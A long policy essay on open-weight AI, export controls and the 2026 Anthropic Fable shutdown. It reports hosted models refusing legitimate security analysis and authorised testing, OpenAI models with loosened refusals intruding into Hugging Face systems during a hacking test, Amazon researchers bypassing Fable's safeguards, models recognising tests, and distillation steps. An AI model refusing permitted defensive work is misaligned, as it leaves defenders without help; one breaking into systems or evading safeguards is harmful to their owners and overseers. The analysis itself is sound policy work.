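A month later, Hugging Face needed a substitute during an attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system broke into some of the company's internal systems in July. Staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. They then ran Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. With AI, they did in hours what would usually take days, without sending the attack data or stolen credentials outside the company.

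*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model that refused came from a leading American company, which Hugging Face did not name. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, took the incident as proof that America should not limit its models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said that open source was the fastest way to give every defender the attackers' capabilities. But in its own account, Hugging Face drew the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, and added that the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

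On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had caused the intrusion during an internal test of hacking ability. For the test, OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse requests. The incident is therefore no evidence of how often criminals use open models, but it shows that a closed model can do harm outside its developer's systems even when nobody steals the weights.

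The incident is also weaker evidence than it first appears that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was good enough to analyse the log. Hugging Face only needed a fairly capable model that would not refuse.

Closed developers can meet part of this need by relaxing safeguards for vetted customers. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security teams. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) also favours tiers of access with real accountability, and says that AI companies regularly refuse even authorised security testing. But a company already under attack may not have time to be vetted, and a vetted company would still have to send sensitive data to the AI provider. An open model avoids both problems, but it responds just as readily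 to an attacker's requests.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered the industry letter in a post for Anthropic and agreed with much of it. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

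His greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will build more powerful models than America's, and he thinks openness is irrelevant to that. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its military and security services. He proposes to reduce this danger by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and by stopping industrial-scale distillation. His second concern is misuse and models with faulty goals. He thinks open weights could add to these risks because the developer loses control of the weights.

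Amodei read the letter as claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He rejected both claims and thought the opposite was at least as likely. The companies had been a little more careful than he suggested, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, but they gave little evidence for this apart from the comparison with open-source software.

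Research on safeguards supports both sides. Outsiders have learned a lot from open models, but an open model's safeguards have to withstand attempts to remove them by people who have the weights. The most promising methods work during training, when only the developer has control. One method filters dangerous material out of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training but also discarded many harmless documents. Another version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

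Amodei points to newer research by the company AE Studio with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add small groups of extra neurons, called modules, to every layer of a model. Each module covers one dangerous subject. When the training text is about virology, for example, only the virology module learns from it, and the general weights stay fixed. The developer can later delete that module, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. With four modules, each either kept or deleted, one training run gives 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 versions of the model. A developer could publish a version without the virology module and keep the full version for vetted laboratories.

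Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. The deletion also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on a small amount of malicious data. But the largest model tested had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 is more than 500 times as large. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. This could be a particular problem for hacking, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Removing that skill would weaken the model for defenders too, which is what the security experts feared in June.

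### When does defence keep up with attack?

Cybersecurity depends heavily on how quickly people repair flaws. Guariglia notes that different people often discover the same flaw independently, and expects this to happen more as AI makes searching easier. That would make it more useful to fix flaws promptly and less useful to keep them secret.

Suppose a software company uses a closed model to find a flaw and publishes a repair within two months of the model's release (all numbers here are invented). Criminals can't get past the closed model's safeguards, so they have to wait until four months after its release for an open model that can find the same flaw. A customer who installs the repair within a month is protected before then, but a hospital that takes a year is exposed for up to ten months. If the developer had published the closed model's weights immediately, the customer would have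 been exposed for up to three months and the hospital for up to fourteen.

The example supports giving defenders a head start before publishing a model that is much better at hacking. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes a "limited window" to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks become far more common. But a head start directly helps only the defenders to whom the developer gives access, and small organisations may get it last. It also does little for systems that nobody updates.

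Amodei expects biology to favour attackers much more. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. A software fix can reach millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. Giving defenders an equally good model would leave most of that delay in place. This is Amodei's strongest objection to the claim that broad access favours defence, although there is still little evidence about how much current models would help an attacker in a laboratory.

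### What testing could settle

Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they endanger it too. Such tests could settle some, but not all, of his disagreements with the companies.

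| Question | Useful test | What the test can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Will an open model's safeguards survive tampering? | Experts try to remove them by fine-tuning and other changes to the weights | Whether an untried attack would work |
| Does a model help novices do dangerous biology? | Novices try harmless laboratory tasks with and without it | Whether they could carry out a real attack |
| Does a model help cyber defenders more than attackers? | Teams use it to attack and defend the same simulated network | How fast real organisations fix flaws |
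| Does publishing weights speed up work on safeguards? | No test before release can show this | What researchers would have achieved without the weights |

Tests of safeguards can give the clearest answers, but mainly when a safeguard fails, because one successful attack proves that it can fail and some doubt remains even after a hundred unsuccessful ones. Only part of the biological question can be tested before a model is released. Tests can measure how much the model helps an attacker, but not the speed of a vaccine programme, which depends on factories and health agencies. Even if the risk could be measured perfectly, governments would still have to decide how much of it to accept in return for cheaper AI and more research.

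Tests also become less reliable if models can recognise them, and Tse and colleagues say frontier models increasingly can. Testers would then need to look inside the models, as the researchers studying self-preservation did. Developers could allow this without publishing the weights by giving testers the kind of secure access proposed for auditors.

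## What happened when the United States put export controls on AI models?

The United States has put export controls on AI models twice. A January 2025 regulation covered the weights of some closed models, but the government dropped it before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two closed models, and for 18 days it treated a foreigner's use of a chatbot as an export. Neither measure applied to open-weight models.

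### How the export rules work

The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military, terrorist or police uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department handles weapons and the Treasury handles sanctions (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

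An exporter first looks for its product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a control number. The number, the destination and the buyer determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Under "catch-all" controls, BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted American item because of who will use it or for what purpose.

An export can occur under the regulations without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, that counts as an export to Canada, called a "deemed export." Showing the same material to an American citizen or lawful permanent resident does not count as an export.

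The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually imposes controls by publishing a rule, but it can also use a private "is-informed" letter to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes how Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letters take effect immediately, without public comment, and often precede a public rule.

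The exclusion for published material matters most for open models. The regulations do not cover technology or software that the public can already get and share without restriction, such as a journal article or a program on an open website, so a developer who posts a model's weights for anyone to download has not needed an export licence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of it concerned advanced chips, but it also created control number 4E091 for the weights of certain closed models. Officials feared that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and foreign militaries, and make mass surveillance easier.

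The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, as in President Biden's 2023 order. BIS left published weights out altogether. It also exempted any closed model whose developer had used less training computation than the most advanced published model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The working threshold was therefore the higher of two numbers:

threshold = max(10<sup>26</sup>, operations used to train the most advanced published model)

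If a company had published a model trained with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer have been controlled, even though it was above the original limit. A developer could determine for itself whether its model was controlled, or ask BIS to decide.

At the time, the second number probably made no difference. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, among the biggest open models of 2024, had 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training took about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a little over a third of the fixed threshold.

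The exemption was close to a marginal-risk test, since keeping a closed model from foreign buyers achieves little if they can download an open model that is just as good. But it compared models by the computation used to train them, which is an imperfect measure of capability. A closed model might stay controlled even though an efficient open model trained with less computation matched it. An inefficient open model trained with enormous computing power could also exempt closed models far better than itself.

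Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying that it would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The administration's objections did not address whether exporting the most capable closed weights would be dangerous. A year later, Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) still described 4E091 as unenforced.

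### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic did not publish the weights of either. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable with the government beforehand and had the government's approval to release it (in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

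Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide" or giving access to any foreign person, wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties.

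Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the new models, also lost access. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the problem.

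Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he did not explain how. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave a fuller account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had shown that Fable could help make a working cyberweapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

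Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the method as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer could make a jailbreak-proof model.

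Anthropic later tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight of the other models it tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the report's one proof of concept. The reported bypass therefore added very little marginal risk.

This evidence is limited because Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong reason to want its product back. The tests also covered only the tasks in Amazon's report, while officials may have worried about what else someone could extract from a model with Mythos's underlying abilities. Anthropic replies that the method unlocked one narrow behaviour and none of the abilities specific to Mythos. The government has not published the evidence that would settle the matter.

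### How the controls ended

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the fault first, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, could do the same things. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency review and public notice process that they understood ECRA to require for emerging technologies. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

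On 26 June, Lutnick partly eased the order. He let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" in talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Fable remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements again.

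On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and customers regained access to Fable the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The classifier would also make Fable refuse harmless coding requests more often, the company said. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

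Those promises went well beyond the fault Amazon had found. Anthropic says some of them continue earlier work, and that it wants rules of this kind for the whole industry. But Anthropic made the promises while its best products were off the market and only Lutnick could decide when they returned, so it is hard to know how freely the company agreed.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is in ECRA and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is in the regulations and lets BIS require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries. But both apply to exports, and when a customer in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer is sent to Canada.

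The case against Commerce starts with its own regulations, under which a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

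BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website and that companies have relied on them widely. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. The bill is some evidence that BIS does not already have that power, though legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt.

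Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model allows distillation, which can copy some of the model's abilities without transferring any files. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. But the Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering object code, which is also slow and incomplete, and which BIS does not treat as a release. The risk of distillation would also justify a limit on very heavy or suspicious use better than a ban that covers even a single question from a Canadian.

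Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, which might include software for cyberattacks. If Fable gave a foreign customer such information, the answer would plainly have reached that customer. This seems the more promising argument for a narrow order. However, Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone build. Most of what people ask a chatbot also has nothing to do with weapons.

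The military intelligence provision raises a separate problem because it is tied to particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person in the world. The firm does accept that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might also have invoked the published exclusion. That looks like a weak defence, because the public could use Fable but not get a copy of it.

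| What happens | What the foreign person gets | Is it an export under the rules as they stood? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sends unpublished weights abroad | The whole model | Yes |
| A foreign employee in the US works with unpublished weights | The model's technology | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A foreign customer asks a hosted model a question | An answer | Probably not, though Commerce acted as if it were |
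| A hosted model gives a foreign customer controlled technical information | That information | Possibly |
| A foreigner downloads published weights | The whole model | No, because of the published exclusion |

Another agency might have had just as much difficulty. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, which protects "informational materials", and those might include a model's answers.

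The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary customers, based on the text and past practice. Commerce's position is stronger for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly. Commerce might also have done better in court than the wording suggests, since Cremean finds that judges usually uphold the government's decisions on exports. Before the letter leaked, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use of a model is an export.

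### The lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, and they had been using Fable. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued in *Legion Legaltech v. United States* that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the emergency-powers statute behind sanctions. It also argued that Commerce had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions.

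The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential". "Existential" may be an exaggeration, since Legion could still use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. ECRA would also have been an obstacle to the suit, because it exempts most export decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion had a better chance of winning if it could show that the statute gave Commerce no power over hosted access.

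No judge decided either point. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI would face the same threat until there were clear rules. Commerce neither won nor lost the legal argument, and nothing in the outcome stops it from sending another such letter.

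### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that signed the 2024 joint letter, called the order haphazard. EFF pointed out that models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary scheme, in which developers offer the government a model for testing 30 days before release. It did not think Mythos was dangerous enough to justify singling it out. It also argued that export controls are unusually easy to abuse, especially when one official can impose them without clear standards. EFF objected on free speech grounds as well, which is a separate legal argument.

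Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. EFF considered the blacklisting unconstitutional retaliation and suspected that the export order might be too, but allowed that the order might just be a misguided security measure.

The evidence on the government's motive is mixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But officials had approved Fable's release days before the order and lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if they were set on harming the company. Anthropic was also not the only developer under pressure. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*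 reports that OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners at the government's request.

The objection about standards applies even if every official acted in good faith, because other developers could not tell from the order what would lead to a similar order against them. If the test was whether anyone could get past a model's safeguards, every model would fail it. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. EFF accepts that real cyber risks may eventually justify limited regulation. Mayer Brown describes a more orderly option under existing law, in which BIS would identify the technical features that concern it and then publish a temporary control that applies to every developer.

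### What the case means for published weights

The June order is not a precedent for controlling open models. Both Anthropic models were closed, and the published exclusion stayed in force throughout. Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone could download, remained available while Fable was shut off.

Open weights also raise a different legal problem from hosted models. It is doubtful that hosting a model exports anything, but posting weights online sends the entire model abroad, and the developer avoids the licence rules because of the exclusion for published material. BIS could try to narrow that exclusion by changing its regulations, though it would then face a constitutional challenge. It might also send an is-informed letter to a developer who has announced an open release but not yet made it. Because the weights would still be unpublished, the developer could not rely on the exclusion as safely.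 Such a letter is more plausible after the Anthropic case, in which Commerce acted against a single model within days and without publishing its evidence.

The shutdown would not have stopped Legion's work if the company had used an open model, because its Canadian developers could have kept using a copy on the company's own machines. But if Anthropic had published Fable's weights on the day of release, Lutnick's letter three days later would not have affected the copies already downloaded, and Anthropic could not have applied its new classifier to every user.

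## Could export controls on weights work, and what would they cost?

To license the export of open weights, the US government would first have to narrow the exclusion for published material. The practical objection is that a licence rule would still fail because weights are files. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in about three hours over a gigabit connection. Copying the model costs almost nothing, and a licence rule would not remove copies that people already have.

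A licence rule could do more before release, because a law-abiding company won't post the weights without a licence. But it would bind only developers within reach of American law, and the most capable open models now come from China. So it would matter mainly for an American open model clearly ahead of its foreign rivals. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective", and proposes instead matching the way each model is released to the risk it poses.

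### What happened with encryption

The argument has a precedent in the 1990s, when the United States controlled exports of encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could usually export mass-market software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and an attacker with enough computers could try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys available to Americans would take 2<sup>88</sup> times as long to search.

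Netscape, which made the leading web browser, shipped a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle workstations to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days.

People soon found ways around the controls. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, released in 1991, spread abroad over the internet. His supporters later exported its source code as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The American company RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption developed there. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

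Estimates of the commercial cost varied widely. The Computer Systems Policy Project, an industry group, warned that American companies could lose as much as $60 billion in revenue by 2000. The National Research Council's 1996 study of encryption policy gave a few hundred million dollars a year as a plausible minimum for the affected market. The $60 billion figure was a forecast by companies that wanted the rules changed, so it deserves the same caution as today's forecasts about AI.

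The government relaxed the rules in January 2000. Companies could then sell most retail encryption abroad after a single review, and anyone could post public source code after notifying the government. Foreign products had weakened the case for the controls, online shopping needed strong encryption, and the government was facing free speech lawsuits as well as pressure from industry and Congress.

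The controls did work to some extent. Many people abroad used the weak browser for years because it was the one they were offered. This probably helped American intelligence agencies, but it also left ordinary users exposed. Some software kept the weak settings long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

The history is a better guide to whether controls are worthwhile than to whether they are legal. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says the 1990s debates settled that the government can control intangible code. The technologies also differ. A skilled programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, but training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, many of them subject to American controls. Foreign substitutes should therefore be harder to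 produce for models than for encryption, though several Chinese companies have produced them.

### The costs, and the evidence since June 2026

CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes officials as weighing the risk that weak controls let adversaries obtain military capabilities against the less obvious damage done by excessive controls. Critics of controls on weights expect that damage to fall on small developers and on America's standing abroad.

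Opponents of export controls argue that compliance would burden small developers most, because it costs about the same whatever a company's size. A developer would have to classify its model, apply for a licence and check the identity of everyone who downloads the model. If this cost a hypothetical $300,000 a year, it would take 15% of a research group's $2 million budget but only 0.003% of a company's $10 billion budget. The identity checks would also end open release as people now practise it.

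Nobody has measured the burden of a licence rule for weights, because the United States has never enforced one. The closest evidence is from June 2026, when Anthropic, a very large company, could not check its customers' nationality and had to block everyone. A university laboratory would be unlikely to manage such checks either.

President Macron of France's remarks at the G7 summit in June are further evidence that that month's order alarmed allies. He warned of the damage if America "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. He thought the American companies would suffer too. Macron already advocated European technology, so his speech shows that the order gave him an argument, not necessarily that it changed his mind.

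Work on the models that an essay in Lawfare presents as a market response to the order must have begun before it, because developers can't train and prepare a model overnight. At most, the order made the models easier to promote. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government released an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana AI also released a model.

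R Street Institute's *Model Panic* claims that the 18-day shutdown boosted Chinese developers and undermined trust in American AI. The loss of trust is plausible, because buyers now have to allow for another shutdown. The boost to Chinese developers is harder to support with usage data, because their models' share of OpenRouter traffic was already rising quickly in the spring, and low prices would explain much of the growth even without the shutdown.

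A foreign government that turns to a Chinese supplier could also come to rely on it for cloud services or chips, even if it keeps the weights it has downloaded. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is repeating the strategy of the telecoms company Huawei by giving the weights away and selling the technology around them.

### The dispute over Chinese models after Kimi K3

Most proposed limits on Chinese models are not export controls, because they restrict what Americans may use rather than what may leave the country.

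Officials had already considered such limits in 2025. The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models, according to Axios reporting relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. Colleagues who feared the rules would hurt innovation blocked them. The Week's *AI* describes a proposed executive order that would have let American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. No host can honestly guarantee that software is secure, so the order would have been close to a ban on hosting these models.

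Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the White House accused the company of distilling American models and suggested that it had evaded chip controls. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Adding Moonshot to it would restrict what Americans can sell or send to the company, but would not by itself forbid anyone from downloading Kimi.

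In a letter to the administration, 179 start-ups quickly objected that denying them foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence", according to Malay Mail's *Chinese AI surge puts pressure on Trump, challenges US giants* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called for an end to the "Kimi Panic", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. Uren also opposed an outright ban, because the models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and had just helped Hugging Face investigate an intrusion.

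Some critics also thought a ban would be unenforceable, and Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that downloadable weights could make enforcement nearly impossible. Individuals and criminals would ignore a ban, but large companies would mostly comply because they have lawyers and auditors, and contracts to protect. A ban could therefore burden mainly legitimate businesses while doing little to prevent misuse.

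Other writers opposed a ban but did not accept all of the industry's arguments. An August essay in Tech Policy Press called banning open models "a terrible idea" but argued that their developers, like those of closed models, should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

By the autumn, policy had moved towards narrower limits on government use. The Department of Homeland Security excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, and China objected, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general ban and no Entity List action over distillation as of mid-October. In November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China were still only recommending wider prohibitions. Their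 report also called for an American alternative and better information about where Chinese models are used.

| Measure | What it restricts | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of DeepSeek | Use by federal civilian agencies | In force |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal use and purchase of Chinese models, and purchase of software that relies on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
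| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Defence Department use of models from at least ten Chinese developers | Proposed |
| Wider prohibition | Use in all government systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure | Recommended on 20 November |
| Entity List designation | American exports to the listed developer | Threatened in July, with none by mid-October |
| Rule on overseas computing | Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips | In force since 19 November |

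Even the procurement limits could affect far more than Chinese companies. Zhou explains that the FIREWALL Act could stop an American firm from selling the government an application built on a restricted model. The Senate provision would also cover "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come largely from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. This would prevent sellers from avoiding the limits by simply renaming a downloaded model. But a buyer may struggle to tell whether a model derives from a restricted one, especially after several companies have modified it.

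### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls of their own on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
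- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations, by measures such as performance, safety, efficiency or amount of use.

The computing threshold matches the one President Biden used in 2023, but no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by 20 October. Their largest training runs took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, passed the size test.

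The two tests give such different results partly because of a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. Beam, an American open model that Zhou describes, has 501 billion weights but activates 23 billion at a time. If its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token gives about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A model that used all 501 billion weights for every token would need about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the same training data. A threshold based on computation therefore understates the size of mixture-of-experts models.

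Developers can also design around the size test. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that the company says performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. The ranking test might cover such a model, but the draft does not specify whose rankings count, and a weak model could qualify because many people use it.

China's draft rules would leave foreigners some access to Chinese open models. Weights that are already public would be exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that exports of open-source AI could get automatic licences, but that deploying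 a covered model overseas would count as an export.

A spokesperson for the commerce ministry promised that applications for the automatic licence would be cleared as soon as they were filed, but Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this would mean in practice. If clearance is automatic, developers will face some paperwork, but if officials can withhold it, they will be able to decide which Chinese models the rest of the world may download.

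The public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final list appears to have come out by early December. ChinaTalk reports that, in the meantime, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

Beijing's motives are probably mixed. The commerce ministry cited the risk of attacks on infrastructure and government systems, while ChinaTalk thinks the ministries are also protecting intellectual property. Before the draft appeared, another essay in Tech Policy Press argued that China was pursuing both openness and security and had not decided how to balance them. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models if it wanted to.

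The draft weakens one argument against American controls. If China began refusing licences for its best models, an American developer that withheld a model would no longer be giving up the market to a Chinese competitor. The draft also weakens the case for relying on Chinese open models to avoid American export policy, although users can keep the weights they already have.

### How distillation gets round controls on closed weights

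A licence rule for exporting closed weights has a different gap. It does not cover distillation, because the original weights never leave the developer's servers. To distil a closed model, a company opens many accounts, sends the model huge numbers of chosen questions and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers.

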